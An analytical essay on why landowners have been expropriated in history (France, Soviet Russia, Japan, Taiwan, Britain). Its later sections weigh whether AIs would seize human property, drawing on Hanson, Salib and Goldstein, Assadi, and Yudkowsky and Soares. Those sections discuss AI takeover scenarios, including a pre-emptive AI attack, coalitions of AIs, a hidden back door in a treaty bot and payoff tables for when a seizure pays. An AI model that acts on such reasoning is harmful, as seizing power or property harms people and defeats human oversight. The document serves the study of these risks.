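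### Tocqueville on the hatred of French nobles

The French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville gave the best-known version of this explanation in 1856. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, he asked why the Revolution broke out in a country where feudal burdens were lighter than in most of Europe. Most German peasants were still serfs, while French peasants had long been free and many owned their plots.

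But their ownership was incomplete. A peasant who bought a field had to pay the local lord a fee on the purchase and then a yearly due that he could not buy out. He usually had to grind his wheat at the lord's mill, and he could not protect his crops from the lord's game.

By the eighteenth century the lord did very little in return. Royal appointees and elected villagers assessed the taxes, repaired the church and managed the parish's property. Nobles had once kept order and helped the weak, and people had put up with their dues much as they now put up with taxes. When the nobles stopped governing, a peasant was paying a neighbour for nothing. English landowners collected some of the same dues, but they also ran the countryside, and Tocqueville thought the English hardly noticed them.

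Tocqueville considered the peasants' ownership equally important. A tenant can deduct the tithe from his rent, so he has little reason to care about it, while an owner pays it out of his own harvest. Tocqueville observed that revolutionary ideas spread fastest along the Rhine, the part of Germany where peasants owned land almost as freely as in France.

About a third of France still had provincial estates, assemblies in which clergy, nobles and town mayors bargained with the crown over taxes. Degrave's *When does local representation matter* tests whether sharing in government made nobles more acceptable to the people in those provinces. It compares provinces with and without estates, and places near the borders between them, using records of rebellions from 1661 to 1789 and the lists of complaints that commoners drew up in 1789. Revolts over taxes were rarer where there were estates, but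 revolts against local elites were more common. Complaints about lords' dues were also more common, but only in the provinces where the privileged had the most influence.

Degrave thinks the elites used their freedom from royal supervision to take more from the peasants. She warns that the provinces may have differed in other ways, and provincial estates were not the village government that Tocqueville had in mind. Still, her results suggest that nobles did not win people over simply by governing them. Miller (2020), in *Feudalism, venality, and revolution*, also doubts that the nobles had lost their power. Lords and office holders opposed the new assemblies of landowners that Louis XVI called in the late 1770s and 1780s, which they saw as a threat to their hereditary power over commoners.

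### What the Revolution took

In August 1789 the National Assembly announced the end of feudalism, but it required peasants to buy out the dues attached to land, usually for 20 or 25 times the yearly amount. Many refused to pay. In July 1793 the Convention, which had replaced the earlier assemblies, cancelled the remaining dues without compensation.

The Assembly had taken the Church's land by then. Talleyrand, the bishop of Autun, argued that the clergy did not own property as other people did, because donors had given it to support particular services. If the state took over those services, it could take the property too. Another churchman, the abbé Maury, replied by warning other owners that their turn would come (Bodinier 2007, *Un acontecimiento en el corazón de la revolución*). In November 1789 the Assembly voted for Talleyrand's proposal by 568 to 346. It also badly needed money, and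 the Church's property was worth about three-quarters of the state's enormous debt. Officials auctioned about 6.5% of French territory to the highest bidders, according to *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (Finley, Franck and Johnson 2020).

Maury was proved right within three years. Many nobles had gone abroad, and the king's brothers were raising an army in Germany. After war broke out in 1792, the legislature nationalised the property of these émigrés. Some deputies had worried about the precedent, because this property was private and the Church's was arguably public, but they blamed the émigrés for the war and wanted them to pay for it. According to Pestel's *French Revolution and Migration after 1789*, the government later declared the émigrés legally dead, and any who came back faced execution.

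But only about a tenth of the nobles emigrated, and those who stayed mostly kept their estates unless a revolutionary court convicted them. Relatives and agents bought back much of the land the state had seized, including 73% of it in the district of Laval. Bodinier estimates that the nobility as a whole lost about a tenth of its land, and in 1825 a law compensated émigré families with government bonds. Nobles had also been eager buyers of Church land despite Maury's warning, and bought 30% of what officials sold in the district of Étampes.

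The revolutionaries did not turn against property in general, and in March 1793 the Convention made it a capital crime to propose a general redistribution of land. Because of inflation, buyers paid perhaps half the true value of Church land and a quarter of the value of émigré land. There were at least 600,000 buyers, and every later government, including the restored monarchy, confirmed their titles.

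Tocqueville's argument therefore explains the loss of the dues much better than the loss of the land. Nobles who lived quietly on their rents usually remained landowners. The state took estates from those it regarded as enemies in a war.

### Idleness as a legal test in Soviet Russia

Russian peasants had been seizing estates for months when the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and abolished the landlords' ownership without compensation. A 1918 law, reproduced in Michigan State University's *Socializing the Land*, also took the livestock and equipment of "non-laboring homesteads" without payment. That year's constitution then made idleness a ground for losing political rights. Marxists Internet Archive's *Article Two* shows that it declared work a duty and adopted the motto that whoever does not work shall not eat. The constitution also let only workers bear arms in defence of the revolution.

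Article 65, which appears in Bucknell University's *Serp i Molot*, denied the vote to anyone living on unearned income, such as interest, profits or receipts from property. It also excluded private traders, monks, priests and anyone who hired labour for profit. Exclusion depended on the source of a person's income, however hard he worked. A shopkeeper who worked fourteen hours a day lost the vote, as did a farmer who ploughed his own fields but hired a man to help him make a profit.

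Russians called these people *lishentsy*, meaning "the deprived". The vote meant little when only one party could win, but officials used the lists of *lishentsy* to deny them more than the vote. When the government rationed food in the late 1920s, it gave them no ration cards. Local authorities evicted many of them from public housing, and schools and universities turned away their children. A person could apply to regain the vote, usually by showing several years of useful work and loyalty to the government. The 1936 constitution gave the vote to almost every adult, except the insane and people whom a court had sentenced to lose it (Bucknell University's *1936 Constitution of the USSR* (1936)).

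By then the government had also seized the property of well over a million peasants and deported them as *kulaks*, or rich farmers. Many had merely farmed more successfully than their neighbours, and working the land themselves had not protected them.

### Which governments redistribute land

Writers since Aristotle have expected democracy to be the main danger to large landowners, because the poor outnumber the rich and can vote to take their land. To test this, the political scientist Michael Albertus collected data on land reform, first for Latin America from 1951 to 1990 and later for other periods and regions. He separated redistribution, in which the state takes private land for less than it is worth, from reforms that pay the market price or give away public land.

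Albertus found in *Autocracy and Redistribution* that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies do. He argues that large redistribution requires rulers who face few obstacles and have a reason to attack the landowners, usually because they rely on other supporters and fear the landowners as rivals. In a democracy, landowners can appeal to courts, lobby an upper house or fund an opposition party, and any one of these may be enough to stop a bill. Albertus thinks peasant protest seldom causes redistribution on its own, though it affects which estates a government takes once it has decided to act.

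Peru is one of his main examples. Army officers under General Juan Velasco took power in 1968 and broke up the great estates, which elected governments had hardly touched. Few of the officers came from landowning families, and the landowners had been powerful enough to threaten any government. In Venezuela, elected governments after 1958 relied heavily on public land. Hugo Chávez, who faced much weaker checks, later seized private estates.

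The pattern arises partly from how redistribution is defined, since democratic courts tend to insist on payment, and a reform that pays the full price does not count as redistribution even if a lot of land changes hands. A military regime may also come to power because a dispute over land has already weakened the old government, so that the dispute explains both the dictatorship and the reform. These doubts apply more to the effect of the type of government than to the effect of a split between rulers and landowners, which Albertus also uses to explain why only some dictators redistribute. His dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, extends the argument to the seizure of banks and natural resources.

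### What the owners were paid

Governments that wanted land but did not want to be seen as confiscating it offered compensation. The value of what they offered varied enormously.

| Reform | Payment on paper | What reduced its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903 | Often more than twenty years' rent in cash, plus a 12% bonus from the Treasury | Courts had already cut rents by a fifth or more |
| Japan, 1946 | Mostly long-term bonds, at prices fixed from 1945 levels | Prices rose more than fiftyfold by 1949 |
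| Taiwan, 1953 | Two and a half years' harvest, in crop bonds and shares in state companies | The low valuation, and shares that many owners sold cheaply |
| Peru, 1969 | Mostly bonds lasting twenty years or more, at the value declared for tax | Hyperinflation in the late 1980s |

Irish landlords did better than Tocqueville's reasoning would suggest. Many lived in England and did little but collect rent, and tenants had organised rent strikes and boycotts against them since 1879. But landlords still sat in the House of Lords, which could block a bill, and the British government could borrow at low interest. Most landlords were glad to sell under the Wyndham Act of 1903, through which the Treasury lent tenants the whole price of their farms, to be repaid over 68 years in instalments lower than their old rents.

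Japanese landlords had also blocked serious reform while they had influence in parliament. After Japan's defeat, the American occupation authorities ordered the government to act. An owner who did not live in the village had to sell all the land he rented out, while a resident landlord could usually keep about a hectare of it. Prices were not raised to match inflation, so tenants got their farms for almost nothing. Landlords kept the right to go to court, and they sued, arguing that the new constitution entitled them to just compensation. In 1953 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the payment was just, despite the inflation, because it did not have to equal the market price.

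Taiwan's government had learned from inflation and paid most of the compensation in rice and sweet potatoes, but it set the price low, at two and a half years' harvest. The law had already limited rent to 37.5% of the main crop, so this was less than seven years' rent, about a third of what an Irish landlord commonly received. The ruling party had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, and its leaders had few ties to the island's landlords. The same party had promised land reform on the mainland for two decades but done little, because it depended on landlords there.

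### The British aristocracy

In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of Britain's land. Most farmed little of it themselves, but they ran the counties as unpaid magistrates and dominated both houses of Parliament. Over the next forty years they lost most of this power. Secret ballots and a wider franchise weakened their hold on voters, elected councils took over most county business in 1889, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most bills.

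Their incomes fell too. Cheap grain from America roughly halved the price of wheat between the 1870s and the 1890s, and rents in the grain-growing counties fell sharply. Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894. The top rate was 8% at first, 40% by 1919 and 80% after the Second World War.

Many families had to sell land, but they sold at market prices and invested much of the money elsewhere. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, although later research suggests this is too high. Factory owners' heirs faced the same tax. Some families gave their houses to the National Trust, a charity, and went on living in them. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

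Britain's landlords had stopped governing by 1911 but kept their estates, which suggests that losing this role does not by itself explain why owners elsewhere were expropriated. Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, attacked them in speeches as idle men who grew rich while others worked. His government taxed them and broke the Lords' veto but did not take their land. Most British voters by then lived in towns and wanted cheap food, pensions and housing more than they wanted a farm.

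One English dispute does closely fit Tocqueville's claim that French peasants tolerated tithes as tenants but began to hate them as owners. Tenants who bought their farms after the First World War also took on the tithe, which their landlords had been responsible for paying. When crop prices fell, thousands of them refused to pay it, and in the early 1930s crowds stopped bailiffs from removing cattle. Parliament abolished the charge in 1936 and compensated the Church and other tithe owners with government stock.

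### Whether idleness caused the losses

Landlords in Kent, Cork and Hokkaido all lived on rent, yet their losses ranged from higher taxes to nearly everything they owned, so idleness alone cannot explain why owners were expropriated. Managing their own farms did not reliably protect owners either. In 1945, the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany took every estate larger than 100 hectares without payment, including many that the owners managed themselves, and drove most of the families out of their districts.

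Peasants had outnumbered landlords for centuries almost everywhere, usually without getting the land, so their numbers alone don't explain much. Their numbers mattered when they could act together, as Irish tenants did with their boycotts and Russian villagers did when the army was falling apart.

War more often preceded the seizures, as it did in France, Russia, Japan and eastern Germany. It gave governments a reason to call owners enemies and destroyed the forces that had protected them. But Peru's reform came in peacetime, and Britain fought two world wars without confiscating its landlords' estates. Foreign occupation removed landowners' political protection most completely, because neither the Americans in Japan nor the Soviets in Germany needed their support.

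Occupation is an extreme case of the split between rulers and landowners that Albertus describes, and this split seems to explain more than the other causes. The Kuomintang provides especially good evidence, because the same party redistributed land in Taiwan after failing to do so on the mainland, and the main thing that had changed was its dependence on landlords. But these cases are not a random sample, and a split is easier to identify after the landowners have lost.

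Landowners' idleness probably mattered more once a government could take land and had to choose whose to take. Japan's reformers took all the land of absentee landlords but let those who lived in the village keep some. Absentee landlords were easier to single out, and their tenants, who stood to get the land, had little reason to defend them.

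## Whether AIs would fear the precedent of taking human property

Landowners who lived on rent were in most danger when a new government did not need their support. If AIs came to do nearly all useful work, most people would be in a similar position. They might still own land, houses and shares, but AIs would no longer need their labour and might be able to take everything they owned.

Some writers think AIs would leave human property alone even if they cared nothing for people. In their version of the precedent argument, AIs would need secure property among themselves, and an AI that saw others rob people would have to consider that it might be next. "Fear" here means only that the AI takes this risk into account when it acts.

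### Proposals for sharing a legal order with AIs

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about what robots want than about whether both sides accept the same law. What robots want hardly matters, he argued, if they get it mainly by trading. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly needs a country that respects his savings. Hanson's condition was that the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves (reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*).

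*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, begins with the obvious objection that an AI able to take someone's property will apparently do so if the property, minus the cost of taking it, is worth more than what the owner would produce with it. Under this rule, someone who produces nothing has no protection. The rule leaves out the precedent argument's point that taking the property would damage the AI's dealings with other AIs.

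The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein rely on trade instead. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from the present law, under which a company owns its AI and may switch it off or retrain it. An AI with its own goals therefore has a motive to attack first, and so do people. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

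One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine design. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, both gain more than 5,000 from 1,667 deals, which is more than either could have won by attacking.

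This result holds only if both parties are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed. But if each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is still better. For trade to be better, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per deal. That is about 20% a year with one deal a day, but less than 1% a year with one a month. Even patient parties will attack if each expects the other to, so the law also has to convince each side that the other intends to keep trading.

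People must also have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs are better at every task. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. It would rather pay people to maintain its machines than use its chips to control repair robots. If it is short of energy instead, it gains by seizing the world's power supply and letting people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that rights for AIs would not protect people once AIs had no use for human labour, or against an AI that could win a conflict while losing almost nothing.

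### Assadi's argument

Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, expects human labour to become worthless and thinks people could be safe anyway. His argument in *The case for AI property rights* has roughly four steps:

1. Many AIs will exist, and they will need secure property in order to invest and to trade with one another.
2. They will acquire property gradually, under the same law that protects human owners.
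3. If AIs then took everything people owned, other AIs would trust that law less.
4. The AIs would lose more from this distrust than they gained from the seizure.

It follows that even AIs with very strange aims would respect human property. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, without the risks of a revolution.

Assadi also thinks property rights for AIs would push companies to make safer ones. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to hand its wages over. Daniel Filan, interviewing him for the podcast *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that a company able to do this could make an AI do anything the company liked, so people would not need property law to protect them. Assadi answered that the first AIs would probably be easy to control but that the values of later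 ones would drift. He hopes that AIs will depend on the property system by then.

Both his plan and Salib and Goldstein's need new laws. Idaho and Utah have instead forbidden legal personhood for AI.

### One dominant AI, or several that trust each other

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI could do everything it needed by itself, because it would have no partners to alarm. People usually imagine such an AI emerging from an explosion of self-improvement, which could happen if every doubling of total research effort brought more than one doubling of software efficiency. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that past AI research met that condition. But past researchers also got more chips and data every year, while AIs in a sudden explosion would have to work with what they had. He therefore guesses that the chance of an explosion is 5–10%. This is a large part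 of why he told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, find it hard to say whether one AI would dominate. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that several AIs could reach the same result by jointly building one successor to represent them all. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds and see what they intend to do, whereas people have to judge a business partner's honesty from his record.

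Assadi doubts that this would work so well. Modern AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the AIs themselves. Rational parties can fail to agree because each hides its true strength or because neither can commit to keeping the agreement. AIs might build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it that a weaker party might be unable to detect.

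He is probably right that AIs will not cooperate perfectly, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires much less. The AIs only have to be confident that those who rob people will not rob other AIs, and they might get that confidence without inspecting any minds.

### Hens, ants and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could take human property and still keep its promises to other AIs without any inconsistency. They compare this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which doesn't lead anyone to think he is a thief or his neighbours to stop lending him tools. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. Few would expect the mice to stay in charge for long, even though nobody can say exactly how the people living there would take over.

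Assadi replies that people do not trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that people would hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand wages. AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. A large gap in sophistication does not prevent trade either. Amazon does not take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he could not explain Amazon's corporate structure.

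Filan pointed out to Assadi that people could spare pigs, which in some sense understand that they do not want to die, to set a good example for future AIs, yet almost nobody does. Assadi answered that animals do not observe a rule against killing one another, so people are not breaking a mutual arrangement. He added that most people have never thought about a more capable successor, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming.

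The second answer is fairly good, but the argument about communication doesn't explain why people feel free to destroy an anthill, only why they don't hire ants. An infant can't understand an offer either, yet he can own a house. The ice-cream seller is safe largely because police and courts that Amazon does not control would protect him. If AIs ran both, he would be safe only if they counted him among the owners they protected.

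### A boundary as clear as race

Slave auctions did not lead white farmers in the American South to think they might be sold too, because the law drew the line by descent. AIs could draw an even clearer line, since telling a living person from a computer program would not require knowing anyone's ancestry. The line would become less clear if people could add machinery to their minds, or if engineers could make digital copies of human brains. Filan would count such copies as human.

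Assadi answers that most natural divisions among people never lead to war, and that mixed groups of people and AIs might compete with other mixed groups. The world wars give this some support, since European governments fought their neighbours with the help of allies from other continents. He also argues that denying AIs all rights would itself create a dangerous division between AIs and people, by giving every AI the same grievance. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as when Dessalines had most of the remaining French in Haiti killed in 1804.

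Equal rights would remove that grievance but not the boundary, as German Jews found after more than sixty years of legal equality.

Whether AIs would fear the precedent would depend largely on how they justified the seizure. Lincoln's objection to justifying slavery by intellect applies here too. Taking human property because people were slow or useless would also threaten slower AIs, but taking it because the owners were biological would threaten no other AI.

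### What AIs would gain and risk

Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AIs take everything, their wealth grows by *h*/(1 − *h*). To illustrate with invented figures, if people own 20%, the AIs' wealth grows by 25%, and an AI that had 8 units ends up with 10. If people own 1%, the AIs' wealth grows by about 1%.

Let *p* be the added chance that an AI later loses everything because the seizure set a precedent. If *p* is 20%, an AI with 10 units after the seizure keeps 8 on average, which is what it had before. So when people own 20%, a seizure leaves the AI better off on average only if *p* is below 20%. In general, a seizure leaves the AI better off on average if *p* is smaller than *h*, the share people own.

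The size of *p* depends on what rule other AIs think the robbers were following. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some later group of AIs will have the power and the motive to rob others. Then *p* is 50% times the chance that this group treats the first seizure as permission.

| What other AIs think the rule was | Chance of treating it as permission | *p* | If people own 20% | If people own 1% |
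|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong may rob the weak | 60% | 30% | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Owners who do no useful work lose their property | 30% | 15% | Pays | Does not pay |
| Biological humans lose their property | 1% | 0.5% | Pays | Pays slightly |

Fear of setting a precedent would therefore protect people better if they owned a small share of wealth than if they owned a large one, but a sharp boundary between humans and AIs could remove that protection in either case. People would be most at risk if AIs became able to rob them while humans still owned a great deal.

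When people own only a small share of wealth, the direct damage from a seizure may deter AIs better than fear of the precedent. If people own 1%, a seizure that destroys more than 1% of all wealth leaves the AIs poorer even if it sets no precedent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Slower growth would add to the damage. If growth fell from 10% to 9% a year because AIs invested less, the gain from the seizure would be gone in a little over a year.

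But the AIs might not share the gain equally. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, and a group of AIs with a tenth of all AI wealth takes all of that 1%. The group becomes about 10% richer, so its members can expect to gain from the seizure unless *p* exceeds about 9%. The other AIs get nothing and bear the same risk, so they have a reason to stop the group if they can. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another in this way.

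Filan worried that even if each AI was unlikely to try to expropriate someone, one of many might. He imagined that each had a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. He thought that property rights, once broken, would be hard to restore, and Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible.

### Whether AIs expect to become useless

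Assadi's best answer to the boundary objection is that AIs will become obsolete too. He described to Filan an economy with three kinds of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to best. If the others robbed people for being useless, the A AIs would see that they too would one day be useless and still own their savings. Taking everything from idle owners would set a bad precedent for anyone who expects to stop working.

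Filan asked what would happen if the best AIs could never become obsolete, because no further improvement was possible. Suppose they did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might stop working, or demand higher wages, once they saw the humans robbed. The best AIs could respond by destroying the weaker ones and running more copies of themselves on the captured computers. This temptation would be new, because conquerors have never been able to copy themselves onto captured land. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own computers first. He added that the economy would always need small, cheap AIs for simple tasks, so the best AIs would soon have to build replacements.

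These replies show that a seizure could be expensive, but they assume that an obsolete AI resembles a pensioner. It might instead upgrade itself, or leave its property to a successor with the same aims. Then it would never be an idle owner, and would not worry about idle owners being robbed. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded as well. They might be, but engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be. Assadi suggests that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their savings, but he does not want to rest his argument on this.

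His reply also works only if other AIs think that people lost their property for being idle. If weak AIs thought people lost it for being biological, they would have less to fear, even if they were sure they would become useless.

### Alaska, War Communism and other cases

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not take everything Alaskans own, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. This precedent argument is plausible here because no sharp boundary separates Alaskans from other Americans. They differ only in where they live, and a majority could pick any state next.

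War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21, is his main evidence that insecure property ruins an economy. The government nationalised industry without payment, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Civil war caused some of this collapse. The policy also threatened nearly everyone who produced anything, which gave them a reason to produce less. By contrast, the Nazi government robbed a precisely defined group, and other German owners kept investing.

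Assadi draws a different lesson from Germany. He adapts the "first they came for" lines of Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first and became a dissenter when the government turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller's case shows that a boundary can move. But in those lines, written after the war, he confessed that he had not spoken up earlier, and a precedent deters nobody if the people outside the boundary notice the danger only when it reaches them.

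Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of a rational total seizure. In the early nineteenth century British colonists took almost the whole island, killed many of its Aboriginal people and sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system and the absence of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. The last point is doubtful, because in the early 1830s the colonial government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded surviving groups to leave by talking to them and making promises. Assadi also calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, a description their living descendants reject. Whatever the colonists' reasons, they went on buying, selling and inheriting the land under English law.

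Assadi infers that people will be safer if AIs join the human economy gradually than if a separate society of AIs suddenly confronts them. That seems right, but joining an economy did not protect the Cherokee, who had treaties with the United States and had adopted American methods of farming and government. Assadi thinks their removal was irrational because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But the distrust spread among other Native Americans, while the white Georgians who received Cherokee land by lottery kept secure title to it.

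Assadi contrasts removal with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of giving tribes tools and training in return for most of their land. Jefferson expected that tribes would need far less land once they farmed it intensively, and Assadi suggested a tenth as a rough figure. He described the policy to Filan as a partly forced sale, and called it economically rational without claiming that it was just. By this standard, AIs could also find it rational to take most of what people own, as long as they left enough to avoid a war. Assadi's argument is mainly about total seizure and extermination, and he expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions.

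The historical example that best supports the precedent argument is in a footnote by Salib and Goldstein, quoting the historian Pieter Emmer. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent them money could not get it back, and grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Outsiders could not tell who was a secret Jew, and a lender could lose money without being accused of anything.

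AIs that had lent money to people, or owned shares in the same companies as people, would also lose if AIs seized human property carelessly. A more careful group could compensate the creditors, as Parliament did when it abolished colonial slavery.

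## How humans could lose legal standing gradually

People could also lose most of the value of legal personhood without any AI or coalition seizing power. A woman might still own her house and have the right to sue, yet be unable to pay the tax on the house or answer a lawsuit in time. This could happen without anyone repealing a right or intending to harm her.

### Why institutions have needed people

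Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets have served people partly because these institutions could not run without them. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions simply by being needed, which is easy to overlook because no government has ever been able to do without people.

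A government needs taxes, so it has a reason to build schools that make people productive. It also needs soldiers, who can ask for something in return. In 1918, two years after conscription began, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

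If AIs did the work and the policing, and companies run by AIs paid most of the taxes, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their people. Kuwait gets most of its revenue from oil and has no income tax, so it could take citizenship from tens of thousands of people at little cost to its treasury. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. Oil money removes one reason for a government to look after its people, but it doesn't determine how the government will treat them.

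Governments now depend on the taxes people pay. If that dependence were lost, a basic income would not restore it, because people living on the payments would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, and a worse one in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities.

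### Taxes and rules

Suppose a family owns a house on land that would rent for $24,000 a year. The interest rate is 5%, and the owner pays a yearly tax of 1% of what the land would sell for. The price of land is then roughly:

price = yearly rent ÷ (interest rate + tax rate)

The family's land is worth $400,000, and the tax is $4,000. Then a company run by AIs offers $1.2 million a year to build a data centre there. The land's price rises to $20 million and the tax to $200,000. The family cannot pay that from a pension, but it can sell and be rich.

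Suppose the legislature taxes the whole rental value instead. Many economists like such taxes because they don't reduce the supply of land. The family owes $1.2 million a year and cannot sell the land for anything, since a buyer would owe the same tax. It has to leave. The statute never mentions humans, and a judge can apply it impartially.

From 1906 the Interior Department could declare Native American landowners competent and give them full title to their land. Full title improved their legal position on paper, but it also made the land taxable, and many owners who had little cash lost their land when they could not pay the tax. The British aristocracy also sold many estates under pressure from taxes, though at market prices.

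Legislators can easily protect owners from this if they want to. Since 1978, California has limited increases in a home's taxable value to 2% a year until the owner sells. Legislators could also divide the revenue from a land tax equally among citizens, so the family would receive a little from every data centre in the country. A land tax is therefore dangerous mainly if people have already lost their influence over the legislature.

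### The fading of an aristocracy

People might instead keep all their property and become unimportant anyway. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. In this comparison, people are the landowners and AIs are the industrialists.

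Suppose, for illustration, that people start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows by 10% a year and AI wealth by 20%. After 53 years each group owns half, and people are more than 150 times richer than when they started. After another 53 years, people own about 1% of all wealth.

AI wealth might grow faster than human wealth, partly because people spend some of their income on living. New fortunes tend to come from new industries, and it is hard to invest in companies that do not exist yet. Landlords knew what a field could yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of it, but they could not tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so manufacturers kept much of the gain. Shareholders also know less about their companies than the managers do, and would know even less if the managers were AIs.

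One weakness of the comparison is that industrialists could own what they earned, while an AI that belongs to a company earns for its owner. Without a right to own property, AIs could not build fortunes larger than people's. Even an AI that could keep its wages would compete with copies of itself, which would push its wage down to roughly the cost of running it.

Most people could still lose ground to a few human owners if money came to buy more than it does now. Billionaires today cannot simply buy talent, and newcomers with better ideas sometimes beat them. If anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher, newcomers would lose that advantage, and people who were already rich might stay rich indefinitely.

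Some people who expect human influence to decline do not mind, as long as the decline is peaceful, meaning that AIs do not rob people, subvert the courts or make the planet uninhabitable. They point out that many aristocrats lived as well after losing influence as before, since most of the new wealth was not taken from them. They also think that an AI with a mind as complex as a person's would have as good a claim to freedom and influence as a child who grows up and becomes powerful.

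That definition assumes that people would keep their property rights, which is the point most in doubt. A duke who lost his influence could still sit in the House of Lords, and the courts that protected his investments also protected his neighbours'. People who owned 1% of everything and had no say in the law would depend on AIs continuing to respect their property rights. The moral argument may be right about AIs with minds like ours, but it supports sharing influence with them, much as grown children normally get a vote without taking away their parents'.

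### Guardians and advisers

Courts might also come to treat people as incompetent compared with AIs. If every prudent owner followed an AI adviser, a judge might regard refusing its advice as evidence of incapacity, as Roman magistrates regarded a spendthrift's habits. A relative or creditor could then ask the judge to appoint the AI as the owner's guardian. The Osage suffered under a system in which officials decided who was competent and guardians profited from findings of incompetence.

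Current law mostly favours letting people make their own decisions. A court in England cannot treat someone as unable to decide merely because she decides unwisely, and the UN committee on disability rights wants to abolish guardianship altogether. Testing whether a person understands her decision, rather than whether an AI would make a better one, would protect most people.

But people may hand over control voluntarily. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a man, Brad, who wants an AI called Amer to manage his intellectual property or run his charity. The paper warns that the difference between managing someone's property and owning it can quickly disappear in practice. If Brad cannot follow Amer's accounts and never overrules it, Amer in effect makes all the decisions an owner would normally make, even though Brad still legally owns the property and no court has examined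 him.

A good AI adviser could also give people more control, for example by explaining a lease to someone who would otherwise have signed it unread. As with human guardians, much would depend on whether the adviser profits from its position and who checks it. An independent check would be hard to arrange, because probably only another AI could follow an AI's trades.

### Courts and contracts too fast to use

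*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that AI agents will need contracts and courts themselves. An agent doing market research might buy data that never arrives and sue the seller for a refund. If the parties to most contracts were AIs, they would have little reason to keep documents short enough, or deadlines long enough, for humans to keep up.

Suppose a landlord's agent sends a tenant a 4,000-page offer to renew her lease, and the offer lapses after ten seconds. The rule that an offer lapses at its stated time is public and applies to everyone, so it meets the narrow standard of the rule of law. A tenant without an agent of her own still has the legal power to accept the offer, but she cannot read it in time to use that power.

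English courts kept their formal records in Latin until 1733, when Parliament made them use English. Few of the people whose rights depended on those records could read them. Many Americans are in a similar position today when a company sues them over a small debt, and they lose by default because they don't reply.

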